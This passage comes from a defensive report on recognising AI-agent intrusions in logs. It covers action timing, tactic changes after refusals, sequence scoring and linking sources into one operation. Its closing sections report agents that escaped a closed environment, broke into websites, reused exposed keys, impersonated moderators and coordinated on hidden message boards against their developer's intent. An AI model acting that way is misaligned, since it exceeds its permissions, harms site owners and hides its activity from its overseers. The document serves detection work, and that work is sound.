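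A short delay means that no person had to notice the credential and decide where to try it, but it does not show that a model made the decision. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a fixed script that stole false AWS keys from decoy servers. The script worked through a list of file names where developers tend to keep keys, took what it found, and tried the keys on Amazon's cheapest AI model ten seconds later. It ran from Tokyo on 29 August 2026 and from Brussels on 3 September, with the same delay both times. A separate operator made 34 calls in one second with the stolen keys. The script and this operator were both quicker than the agent that Sysdig recorded.

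### Bursts and pauses

A language model writes its reply one token (a short piece of text) at a time. If it produces 100 tokens a second and needs 600 for its reasoning and the next command, the framework has nothing to run for six seconds. The command may be a small program that makes dozens of calls, and it may finish almost at once. The results then go back to the model, and the next pause begins.

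In the intrusion that Elastic Security Labs describes, 56 calls reached AWS in 141 milliseconds, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. No language model can read a result and choose a new action in that time, so a program must have made the calls in a single step. Any model involved would have chosen the program during the pause before the calls. The length of such pauses depends on the model and the task. Erdem's models, attacking one weak server, took about four or five seconds a step.

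A fixed script has no such pauses. Its gaps depend on how fast the network and the target respond and on any delays its author wrote in, so they tend to be the same from one run to the next. People also pause, but they need longer to read a long result than a short one, and they make typing mistakes and take breaks. A model reads a long result quickly and spends most of its time writing, so its pauses should depend more on how much it writes next than on how much it has just read.

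The four gaps from May fit this pattern, since the two longest came before the two longest commands. But a person also takes longer to type a long command, so the pattern does not distinguish a model from a person. Comparing the gaps with reading time would be more useful, but that needs many more than four gaps.

Several agents working at once can hide each other's rhythm. If eight agents share one credential and each acts every ten seconds, the log shows an action every 1.25 seconds on average, with hardly any pauses. The defender has to separate the agents' sessions before measuring the gaps between actions, and can't separate them if the agents also share a session.

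In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how useful the rhythm is for recognising agents that operate a web browser. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude carried out tasks such as filling in forms. They expected gaps under a second within each burst and over a second while the model computed, and they designed four measurements to capture this, including how much the gaps varied and how long the agent took to begin. They then removed measurements one at a time to find out which the detector needed. It still recognised every agent after they had removed all four of these and kept only two others, how often the browser reported mouse movement and how much the length of clicks varied.

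This shows that timing was unnecessary for identifying the agents, but it may still have been informative. The software that controlled the browser produced hardly any mouse movement, which was enough to identify the agents without timing. An attacker who sends commands over SSH doesn't use a mouse, so a server's defender has no equally easy alternative to timing. The human sessions also came from people solving picture puzzles rather than doing the agents' tasks, so they are a poor standard for how people pause in ordinary work.

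In another test, *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to decide which attack sessions belonged to the same campaign. They found that structure and writing style were the strongest signals, and kept timing only as a supplementary measure. These results and the doubts of Bollinger's experts about timing suggest that the rhythm is best used as supporting evidence, for example to decide whether a burst that has already raised an alarm looks more like a script or an agent.

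### How fast thefts have become

The most widely quoted figures on the speed of data theft come from Palo Alto Networks, whose investigators worked on more than 750 serious incidents between October 2024 and September 2025. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* reports that the fastest quarter of intrusions went from entry to data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes the year before. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) presents this fourfold increase in speed under the heading that AI is compressing the attack timeline.

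AI may be part of the reason, but it is unlikely to be all of it, because the period ended before Anthropic disclosed the first large campaign run by agents, in November 2025. Computer Weekly's *Palo Alto Networks*, an analysis of the same report, says that attackers are still early in adopting AI. Palo Alto Networks' press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), credits "AI and advanced automation" together, and automation includes ordinary scripts.

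Palo Alto Networks reports other changes that could save attackers time. Weaknesses in logins and permissions played a material part in nearly 90% of its cases, and attackers more often log in with stolen credentials than break in, which can spare them much of the work between entry and theft. Extortion by encrypting the victim's files fell by 15%, as more attackers went straight for the data. The sample, which consists of companies that called in one firm, may also have changed, and a different mix of victims could shift the figure without any attacker getting faster. Crediting AI with the change would require comparing intrusions that used it with similar ones that did not, but the 72-minute figure combines the two.

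The measured time to theft also depends on what counts as theft. The May intrusion took 68 minutes from entry to the last database command, close to the Palo Alto figure, although an agent probably ran much of it. But the search for credentials began 30 seconds after entry, and most of the remaining time was a gap before the first AWS call.

Amazon researchers reported a very fast case in December 2026. Their decoy posed as a Model Context Protocol server, which gives AI models access to outside tools. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the intruder took 348 milliseconds after reading the tool descriptions to pick the tool that returned cloud credentials, and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*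 (Boero, 2026) adds that it acted almost without human help.

Amazon nevertheless has only "moderate confidence" that the intruder was an AI agent, because a carefully written script could have been just as fast. Its better argument is that the decoy's tools were invented, so a fixed script would not normally know how to use them. The 348 milliseconds fit either explanation, since a fast model might make a choice in that time and a script that searched the descriptions for the word "credentials" would also be fast enough.

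Agents also do not work at any typical speed. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described agents that stole a company's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data*. Kennedy is the only source for this account. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reports that another theft took just under six hours. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, cites a Palo Alto Networks investigation in which attackers using AI did about two weeks of human work in less than ten hours.

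The slowest was a September 2026 attack on universities in East Asia that used an agent framework called Cairn. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon Says Chinese-Nexus Hackers Used Cairn AI Agents* (2026), one operation in the attack took about 16 hours to carry out 148 actions against a database. That is one action every six and a half minutes, slower than many people would work, so a detector that looks only for machine speed would have missed it.

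## Detecting repeated changes of tactic

Even when an agent works too slowly for a speed detector to notice, the log still shows what it does after each refusal.

### What follows a refusal

In a log, a tactic change is a failed or refused action followed by a different kind of action with the same apparent aim. In this invented log, three sources run into failures within about two minutes:

| Time | Source | Action | Result |
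|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | A | Copy the sales file to the backup server | Failed: disk full |
| 02:00:05 | B | Request the page /admin | Not found |
| 02:00:06 | B | Request the page /backup | Not found |
| 02:00:07 | B | Request the page /login | Found |
| 02:00:08 | B | Request the page /old | Not found |
| 02:00:10 | C | Read the customer table | Refused: needs the "reports" role |
| 02:00:19 | C | List the accounts with the "reports" role | One account: nightly-report |
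| 02:00:31 | C | Switch to the account nightly-report | Refused: works only from server R7 |
| 02:00:42 | C | Open a session on server R7 | Accepted |
| 02:00:55 | C | Read the customer table as nightly-report | Accepted |
| 02:01:00 | A | Copy the sales file to the backup server | Failed: disk full |
| 02:02:00 | A | Copy the sales file to the backup server | Failed: disk full |

Source A is a backup script. It repeats the same step every minute until somebody frees space. Many scripts wait longer after each failure or stop after ten, but they don't search for another way to do the job.

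Source B is a scanner with a fixed list of page names, and it would have sent the same four requests whatever the server had answered. When it found a login page at 02:00:07, it went straight on to the next name. A simple count of distinct actions would still make B look about as adaptive as C, because all its requests are different.

Source C behaves like an agent. Its second, third and fourth steps use the names of a role, an account and a server, each of which first appeared in the result of the step before. Nobody could have put R7 on a list in advance without already knowing the network. The aim also stays the same, since C ends by reading the table it could not read at the start.

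A defender can therefore count how many of a source's steps use something from the previous result. This requires logs that record results in full, and many do not. A web server usually records only a status code, and endpoint records often list commands without their output. With such logs, the defender can see that C changed its method but not that C based the change on the error message. The defender can still use a cruder test and compare what a source does after failures with what it does after successes, which will show no difference for a scanner like B.

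Neither test separates an agent from a person. An administrator repairing a broken report might take the same steps as C, and an employee's own AI assistant might take them at the same speed. A script is unlikely to handle five different refusals when getting past each one requires a name specific to that network, although scripts can contain branches for expected errors.

### Scoring a sequence of stages

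Sequence detection replaces each event with the intrusion stage it would belong to. C's five events become data access, discovery, change of account, movement to another machine, and data access again.

The defender then counts how often each stage follows each other stage in the baseline. If ordinary sessions contain 10,000 data accesses and the next event is discovery in 500 cases, that transition has a probability of 5%. A table of such probabilities defines a Markov chain, a model in which the next stage depends only on the current one. Multiplying the probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole. With invented figures for C:

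| Transition | Probability in ordinary sessions | Probability in intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Data access to discovery | 5% | 30% |
| Discovery to change of account | 2% | 25% |
| Change of account to another machine | 4% | 30% |
| Another machine to data access | 30% | 50% |
| All four in a row | 0.0012% | 1.1% |

A low probability in ordinary sessions is not enough to raise an alarm, because every long sequence is improbable. A hundred routine steps, each 90% likely, have a joint probability of 0.003%. The defender should instead divide the last column by the middle one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 940 for C. If one session in 10,000 is an intrusion, more than 90% of sessions with this ratio are still harmless.

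The labels also leave out the names that made C look like an agent, so a script that went through the same stages in the same order would get the same score. Adding the outcome to each label recovers part of the information, since what follows "change of account, refused" can then be counted separately from what follows "change of account, accepted". But this needs far more data, because two outcomes for each of the 14 stages in MITRE ATT&CK (as of early 2026) raise the number of possible transitions from 196 to 784. Few organisations have recorded even one intrusion by agents.

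Sequences also break up easily. If the owner of a stolen account is active at the same time as the intruder, their events alternate in the log, and most of the transitions the detector counts are between a step by one and a step by the other.

### The 400-run study

Erdem's study of May 2026 is a rare measurement of how agents move between stages. The server had three ways in: a web shop with a database flaw, a remote login service with a weak password, and the open file store. The prompt described the job as an authorised security test, named suitable tools and listed the stages in order. Each model had up to 25 steps per run. The results per 100 runs were:

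| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | Different stage sequences | Most common first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | Web shop (90 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | Web shop (67 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | File store (82 runs) |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 69 | File store (63 runs) |

Some of the differences come from how the runs were set up. Overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs, so its success rate is probably too low. By mistake, Claude also ran at a higher randomness setting than the other three models, which makes its variety hard to compare with theirs. The small qwen model mostly failed for a different reason, declaring the job finished too early in 52 runs.

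GPT-4o-mini's 98 different sequences exaggerate the variety a defender would face. Erdem compared complete sequences, so two runs counted as different even if the only difference was a repeated step. GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 steps a run, and sequences that long rarely match exactly. The openings varied much less. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file store first in 82 runs, and Claude's successful runs were almost identical for their first nine steps.

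The transitions differed a lot between models. After a step against the remote login service, Claude always went on to work inside the machine. GPT-4o-mini did so 42% of the time, attacked the login service again 31% of the time, and otherwise mostly turned to the file store or the web shop. A detector built only from Claude's runs would assign a probability of zero to 58% of GPT-4o-mini's transitions from this stage, and a single zero makes the probability of the whole sequence zero. The usual remedy is to reserve a small probability for transitions that have not occurred yet.

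Erdem suggests that defenders watch for the move from reconnaissance to attack instead of for particular commands. The regular openings support this, but the study did not test it. It included no detector and no harmless traffic, so its results could help fill in the intrusion column of a table like the one above, but not the column for ordinary sessions. The models also labelled their own stages, whereas a defender would have to infer them. The framework also shaped the sequences by instructing a model to move on after three steps in the same attack stage. Claude and Gemini attacked the web shop first, which matched the order of stages in the prompt, so a different prompt might well have changed their opening.

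The study also measured what the models did after a command timed out or the framework blocked it. Gemini almost always tried a different command next, and GPT-4o-mini did so 97% of the time. These figures count any new command, even one that also failed, but exclude scans that ran normally and found nothing. Gemini abandoned eight runs after an empty first scan without trying another kind. Agents do not always change tactic when they should, and if an agent gives up, there is no sequence of changes to score.

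Erdem concludes that defenders would have about 30 seconds between the first scan and the first exploitation attempt. This figure is based on the 15 to 30 seconds before the first *successful* break-in. The first attempt may have come earlier, so defenders may have less warning. Erdem cautions that the time consists largely of network delays and the framework's own waiting, depends on one server's weaknesses, and is not a universal property of AI attackers.

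Another detail in the study suggests an error in the opposite direction. The tool that attacked the web shop's database stored its findings, and 398 of the 400 runs reused findings from earlier runs. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds at the fourth step, where Claude and Gemini usually had their first success. Against a server that was new to the tool, they might have needed up to a minute.

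### Two operations run by agents

Real intrusions are less orderly. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes the ransomware attack that compressed about two weeks of human work into less than ten hours. Palo Alto Networks' incident response team investigated the attack and made it public in September 2026. The attacker set the goals and made the important decisions, while several agents worked in parallel on different layers of the victim's defences and passed information to each other in text files.

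The attacker got in through a public programming interface, and an agent mapped the internal services. Other agents searched the company's code for passwords and access tokens, and what they found gave the attacker access to the system that stored administrators' credentials. The attacker then obtained cloud keys by misusing the software that builds and releases the company's programs, and used those keys to run the company's AI models. An attempt to plant a back door in the files that define the company's infrastructure failed because the company had locked those files against unreviewed changes.

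Unit 42 counted more than 50 ATT&CK techniques, or at least one new technique every 12 minutes on average. An intruder needs a new technique for each new stage even when nothing goes wrong, so this is not a count of changes of tactic. Unit 42 describes only one blocked attempt, the locked files, and does not say what the agents tried next.

The number of techniques is a poor measure of danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.27 between number of techniques and risk score across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. All 13,873 actions in the data fitted an ATT&CK category, but ATT&CK has no category for the decision to change course. A defender who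 labels events with ATT&CK has to infer tactic changes separately, from the order and outcome of the events.

Guru and colleagues also found that only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between machines inside a network. Up to March 2026, most of the attackers used Claude to prepare tools, which would leave no sequence of agent decisions in a victim's log.

Unit 42 advises defenders to look for four kinds of repeated behaviour:

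- bursts of requests to programming interfaces
- rapid switches between status codes 401 (credentials refused) and 200 (request accepted)
- several logins in parallel
- sudden use of AI models by accounts that don't normally use them

The switches between 401 and 200 are closest to a tactic change. An agent trying stolen tokens is refused (401), tries another token or another service, and gets in (200). But harmless programs routinely produce the same codes. When a program's token expires, the server returns 401, and the program fetches a new token and repeats its request successfully. The renewed token belongs to the same account and goes to the same service, so a rule that also checks whether the account or service changed should raise far fewer false alarms. Unit 42 gives no thresholds or false positive rates for any of the four signs, so they are suggestions for where to search rather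 than tested detectors.

The theft of credentials that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in September 2026 shows how an agent can adapt without the target's logs recording it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that a financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built an attack framework there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and it yielded thousands of third parties' credentials. The agents ran the scans, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. Riley adds that the traffic came from the first victim's own addresses, which other organisations had little reason to distrust.

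When such an agent repairs a fault in its own scanning program, the target may see only an improved request, or nothing at all. Changing addresses disrupts sequence detection more. Five steps from five addresses look like five sources with one event each, so the detector has no transitions to score. If the steps share an account or a session, the defender can still put them back in order. The organisation whose cloud hosted the framework was better placed to see the whole sequence, provided it recorded the programs running there and their outgoing traffic.

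### Whether retrying helps the attacker

Mittelsteadt and colleagues forecast variation that would make signatures "harder to establish and shorter-lived". *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) emphasises that every attempt gives the defender another opportunity for detection. These claims are compatible, because variation can lower the chance of catching each attempt while failures increase the number of attempts. The IAPS report itself says that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success.

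If the defender has a chance d of detecting each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of k attempts is 1 − (1 − d)^k. The middle column below uses k = 12, the number of waves in the Taiwan operation.

| Chance of detection per attempt | After 12 attempts | After 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 39% |
| 5% | 46% | 92% |
| 10% | 72% | 99% |

If varying its methods cuts an agent's risk per attempt from 5% to 1%, the agent can make about five times as many attempts for the same total risk. Whether variation helps the agent therefore depends on how many extra failures it causes. Some evidence suggests that current tools fail often. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares software before and after a security update, infers the flaw, writes an attack and runs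 it. Google's researchers found that such tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave noisy traces. After two updates to the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and most did not work.

Lohn then models attackers who learn. Each attempt has a probability p of breaking a defence, and a broken defence stays broken. An attacker fails (1 − p)/p times per defence on average, or 19 times if p is 5%. With fifteen such defences, the attacker fails 285 times on average. If the defender detects 5% of attempts, the chance that all 285 go unnoticed is 0.95^285, about one in 2.2 million. Lohn concludes that even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them succeeds is below 5%.

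This is too optimistic, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of failures. Some attackers need far fewer attempts, and they are the most likely to get through. On each attempt at a defence, the attacker breaks it with probability 0.05, or fails unnoticed and tries again with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The chance of breaking it before detection is therefore 0.05/(1 − 0.9025), or 51%. For fifteen defences in a row, the chance is about one in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, we would expect four or five to succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since each further defence roughly halves the number who get through, but it takes 22 defences instead of 15 to bring the risk of at least one success below 5%.

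Both calculations assume the same chance of detection for every attempt, but an agent's learning can change that too. The agent learns from a refusal which methods the defender blocks, so it may avoid them and anything similar. If each attempt halves the chance of detection on the next, starting from 5%, the total chance over twelve attempts is just under 10% instead of 46%, and further attempts add almost nothing. The agent can learn this way only from responses it can observe, so it learns nothing from a silent alarm.

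Attempts can also be dependent without any learning. Suppose the chance of detection is 5% because monitoring covers one machine in twenty and catches everything there. Twelve attempts on the same machine then carry a total detection risk of 5%, because monitoring catches either all of them or none.

Sequence detection favours the defender because a detector that keeps track of earlier steps becomes more likely to raise an alarm with each change of tactic, provided it can link the steps. In the invented log, C's first refusal would not attract attention, but after four transitions the ratio had reached 940.

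The chance of detection depends on an intruder's speed as well as the number of attempts. *Defense in Depth* (2019), on which Lohn's model builds, treats detection as happening at a constant rate over time. If analysts find intruders at a rate of 5% an hour, the chance that an intruder is still undetected after t hours is e^(−0.05t). Two weeks of human work, or about 80 working hours, would then end in detection 98% of the time. If agents did the same work in ten hours, they would be detected only 39% of the time, even with just as many failed attempts. Software that scores every event as it arrives could still use those failures to detect the agents, but this would help only if containment followed quickly enough.

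## Linking separate sources to one operation

Sequence detection works only if the defender can link an operation's steps, and agents working together may spread those steps over sources that each look harmless. Stanley, in *Operation-Level Security for the Swarm Era*, gives the example of a software company's support desk that receives requests about locked accounts from many apparent customers in different time zones. Each request tries a different exception in the identity checks. Any one of them could come from a real customer, but from all of them together the attacker learns which exception is easiest to exploit.

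### One log, four links

In this invented log, P is a visitor to a company's supplier portal, Q is an employee's account, R is a session in the company's cloud storage and S is a customer's program. Each uses a different address.

| Time | Source | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00:02 | P | Send a malformed order to the supplier portal | Error message names the server inv-7 |
| 03:00:09 | S | Download the price list from the public website | Complete |
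| 03:00:20 | Q | Connect to inv-7 | Accepted |
| 03:00:31 | Q | Read a settings file on inv-7 | Contains cloud key K3 |
| 03:00:38 | Q | Test key K3 | Accepted |
| 03:00:52 | R | List the stored files with key K3 | 400 names, including "draft-q8fz" |
| 03:01:05 | Q | Save a file as part-2-of-3.json | Saved |
| 03:30:03 | P | Request the page /draft-q8fz on the supplier portal | Found |
| 03:30:09 | S | Download the price list from the public website | Complete |
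| 03:30:12 | R | Save a file as part-3-of-3.json | Saved |
| 03:30:20 | Q | Copy the orders folder from inv-7 | Complete |

All four sources are active at 03:00, stop for almost half an hour and return at 03:30. Agents can share a rhythm like this because one framework starts them together, or because they all wait for the same slow step. To measure how closely two sources match, the defender can divide the number of minutes in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. P and R score 2/2, or 100%. P and Q score 2/3, because Q was also active at 03:01. But P and S also score 100%, even though S has nothing to do with the attack and was set up by a customer to fetch the price list every half hour.

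If two sources each picked two minutes of the hour at random, they would pick the same two only once in 1,770 times. But people schedule programs for round times, so coincidental matches are more common than that. Here an investigator could clear S by checking older logs, which would show that it has kept the same timetable for months.

A shared reaction to an event is better evidence of a link than a shared timetable. Suppose the company shuts the supplier portal at 03:35. Q and R, which have never used the portal, both stop within a minute, while S returns at 04:00 as usual. A timetable would not explain why Q and R stopped, and a general network fault would probably have stopped S too. Stanley considers such synchronised change the strongest sign of a centrally directed operation, because it is hard to disguise completely.

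Q and R also share a credential, the cloud key K3. K3 is a long random string, so R must have got it from Q, from the same settings file or from some other copy. A rule that links every user of the key needs to exempt the company's ordering software, which has legitimately used K3 every day for two years and would otherwise be counted as part of the attack.

Shared infrastructure, such as a hosting company or a server, is stronger evidence of a link the rarer it is. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if two sources belong to the same operation, divided by the probability if they do not. Suppose P and S both use a hosting company that 5% of all sources use. Even if sources in one operation always used the same host, the ratio would be only 1/0.05 = 20. If both had contacted a private server that one source in 100,000 contacts, the ratio under the same assumption would be 100,000.

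The third link is that one source uses what another has just learned. P received an error message that named inv-7, and 18 seconds later Q connected to inv-7 for the first time. Suppose the company has 500 servers. If Q was about to try a new server anyway and chose at random, the chance of it choosing inv-7 would be 1 in 500. If an agent that knew P's result would choose inv-7 half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/(1/500) = 250.

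As with groups of scanners, this evidence weakens as the number of possible combinations grows. If 1,000 sources were active that night, they form 499,500 pairs, of which only three (P and Q, P and R, Q and R) belong to the attack. The odds that any one pair belongs to it start at about 1 to 166,500, and a likelihood ratio of 250 improves them only to 1 to 666. If the defender compares only the 40 sources that were active in the same minute, there are 780 pairs, and the same ratio makes the odds about even. Narrowing the comparison by timing therefore makes the evidence about Q usable, although timing proved nothing about S.

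P later requested the page /draft-q8fz, whose name R had seen half an hour earlier. Four letters or digits can form about 1.7 million endings, so unless the name also appears somewhere public, P almost certainly got it from R. Finding this kind of link requires logs that record results, as does the test for changes of tactic.

The fourth link is the names of the files that Q and R saved. Whoever divides a job among agents has to put the results back together, and names like part-2-of-3 and part-3-of-3 help with that. They also suggest that there is a part 1 the defender has not found yet. But many ordinary programs number their files this way, so these names are weak evidence. An odd misspelling in both names would be much stronger evidence. Names are also the easiest link to fake or remove, since a single instruction can change them.

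The defender has to avoid counting one fact twice when multiplying likelihood ratios. For example, "Q and R share K3" and "R used a key that Q had found" are largely the same fact.

Stanley recommends storing each suspected operation as a separate object, with a confidence score that rises or falls as events arrive. A high score could justify slowing down the whole group, while a low one might justify only closer logging.

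### Methods from before AI agents

Defenders worked out how to group sources long before attackers had language models. In 2008 Gu, Perdisci and colleagues published BotMiner, a system for finding botnets, which are networks of infected computers that obey one controller. They assumed that computers in the same botnet communicate in similar ways and also carry out similar malicious acts. BotMiner works in four steps:

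1. For each computer inside the network, it combines a day's connections to the same outside address and port into one record. It then measures connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second.
2. It groups records with similar measurements, even if they involve different outside addresses.
3. Separately, it groups computers that carry out similar malicious acts, such as scanning the same port or sending spam.
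4. It compares the two groupings and flags computers that appear with the same partners in both.

The comparison in the last step prevents many false alarms. A hundred office computers may all fetch software updates the same way, but they do not all send spam. In tests on university traffic, BotMiner found botnets with several kinds of control system and raised few false alarms.

In 2014 Cao, Yang and colleagues described SynchroTrap, which ran at Facebook and Instagram to detect groups of fake and stolen accounts. It records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as a page the account liked or the address it uploaded a photo from. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions by either account. If each account likes ten pages and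 eight of the likes match, the similarity is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 67%. Two ordinary users who like ten pages each and have one match would score 1/19, or 5%.

SynchroTrap then links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats accounts joined by a chain of links as one group. In one month it found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns.

Neither method would group P, Q and R. BotMiner detects several computers doing the same thing, whereas these three divide the work. Under SynchroTrap, Q and R match in only one of six distinct actions (17%), even if the defender counts the key K3 as an object, and P matches neither. Agents that divide a job well act on different objects for the same reason that well-organised scanners overlap little.

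Some of this reasoning carries over to AI agents. Cao and colleagues argued that an attacker's accounts act together because the attacker has limited resources and a specific job to do. Agents can vary every command, but a group of them may still depend on a few stolen credentials, and its members have to pass on what they find. A defender can therefore look for one source acting on an object that another has just discovered, rather than for sources acting on the same object as SynchroTrap does, and keep BotMiner's requirement that two separate kinds of evidence agree.

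This requirement is especially important when groups grow by chains of links. A set of 10,000 sources contains about 50 million pairs, so a rule that wrongly links one pair in a million produces about 50 false links. Each false link can add a harmless source to a group or merge two attackers' operations. To prevent this, the defender can require a new member to have two kinds of link to the group, or links to two existing members.

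### Tracing OpenAI's agents

In 2026 outside researchers used several of these links to trace agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating. The agents acted without authorisation, but nobody had sent them to attack anyone. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) because models had accessed Australian government websites in June "in ways they were not authorised to".

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that one swarm of AI agents had permission to use the web, while another had to escape a closed environment before it broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

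The swarm with web access left its clearest traces on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki that it turned into a message board. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts by agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OAIResearchMar26. Names alone are weak evidence of origin because anyone can choose one, and these agents also impersonated the site's moderators. But OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode, so the posts gave researchers a sample of known origin.

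Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave this sample to an AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and reused phrases elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, the volunteer group he belongs to has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds consist of only a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. The volunteers have not been able to connect most of the new sites to any company.

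In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman describe the methods of six sets of investigators. Many searched for strings of data that had appeared on the wiki and on another site at around the same time. Others matched user names or looked for work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Plenty of people look up cancer statistics, but very few coordinate the search through messages on public text-sharing sites. Nolan reports that investigators found more than 100 such messages.

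IP addresses were less helpful. Some belonged to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The wiki agents also used addresses from Amazon, the hosting company DigitalOcean and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The investigators' counts of previously unreported sites ranged from "at least 10" to 23.

Reused access keys were another clue that the sources were linked, but a shared key is strong evidence only if few people could have found it. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that the agents searched the web for exposed keys and used them to get data from a public FBI site on crime statistics. Their queries, along with one user's key, ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University. One of the keys had been on an open code-sharing page, and the researchers told Nolan that almost anyone could have acquired such keys.

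Fetterman notes that the labels the agents gave themselves can also show which agent had which task. Redwood Research describes an agent in the Hugging Face swarm that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its assigned exercise. The agent set up a message board that attracted more than 50 agents within a few hours, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. If an operation numbers its tasks in order, a defender who has seen a random sample of five labels, the highest numbered 160, can estimate the total number of tasks at 160 + 160/5 − 1 = 191.

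Similar behaviour and close timing are not enough to link an incident to a known operation, because another developer's agents could be working on similar tasks at the same time. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents targeted a digital library at the University of New Mexico on 25–26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May and an Australian government health site on 20–21 June, all within the four weeks when the wiki was in use. According to *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026), the researchers attributed the second and third incidents to OpenAI's agents. They sensibly left the first open, although it resembled the other two and took place just two days before the Data USA incident.

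### Different attackers with the same tools

Sources can come from the same company without belonging to the same operation. collusion.wiki judges that the wiki agents and the Hugging Face agents were probably separate swarms, though OpenAI ran both. Attackers are harder to tell apart, because unrelated criminals and spies can use the same software and so behave alike.

ARTEX is the clearest example of a tool that different attackers share. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that a variety of attackers have used it since at least August 2026, in about ten industries. Some wanted money, including those who stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying operation that also used it.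 The attackers often choose the same models too. The FBI reports that DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models dominate on the attackers' ARTEX systems that investigators have examined.

Two intrusions by unrelated operators may therefore have the same pace and order of stages. The FBI notes, for example, that ARTEX users' agents tested stolen cloud permissions with trial runs that changed nothing. If that behaviour comes from the framework, it will appear in the intrusions of many unrelated groups.

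A shared tool becomes weaker evidence of a link as more attackers use it. Finding ARTEX in two intrusions would have a likelihood ratio of up to 1,000 if one intrusion in 1,000 used it, but at most 5 if one in five did. The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, but copies and a paid edition continued to circulate. In early November researchers knew of more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet. A month later, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported 8,427, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the removal. These are counts of internet addresses, so they are only a rough guide to the number of attackers.

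In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its software. They had 14 models carry out research and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same framework, and recorded the agents' clicks, scrolling, typing and timing. They then trained a classifier to recognise the model from these records and scored it by F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's sessions and rarely mistakes other sessions for them. The scores ranged from 45% for the hardest model on one set of tasks to 96% for the easiest on another. Guessing would score about 7%.

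When the researchers tested the classifier on agents running in a different framework, its accuracy fell almost to chance. It had learned to recognise a combination of model and framework. It would therefore group unrelated users of the same combination into one operation, and might count an attacker twice for using two frameworks. Training on both frameworks together brought the average score back to between 74% and 81%, but this requires examples from each framework. The tasks were harmless web browsing, so the percentages may not apply to attacks.

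To tell operators apart, defenders should give more weight to what the operator controls, including the choice of targets, the credentials in use and the place where the stolen data goes. The flow of information between sources is particularly useful. Copies of ARTEX run by two unrelated groups might scan a supplier portal in the same way, but one group's copy can't use a server name that only the other group has discovered. A defender with records from several unrelated ARTEX intrusions can also list the features they all share and ignore those when linking new sources.

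### What a model provider can see

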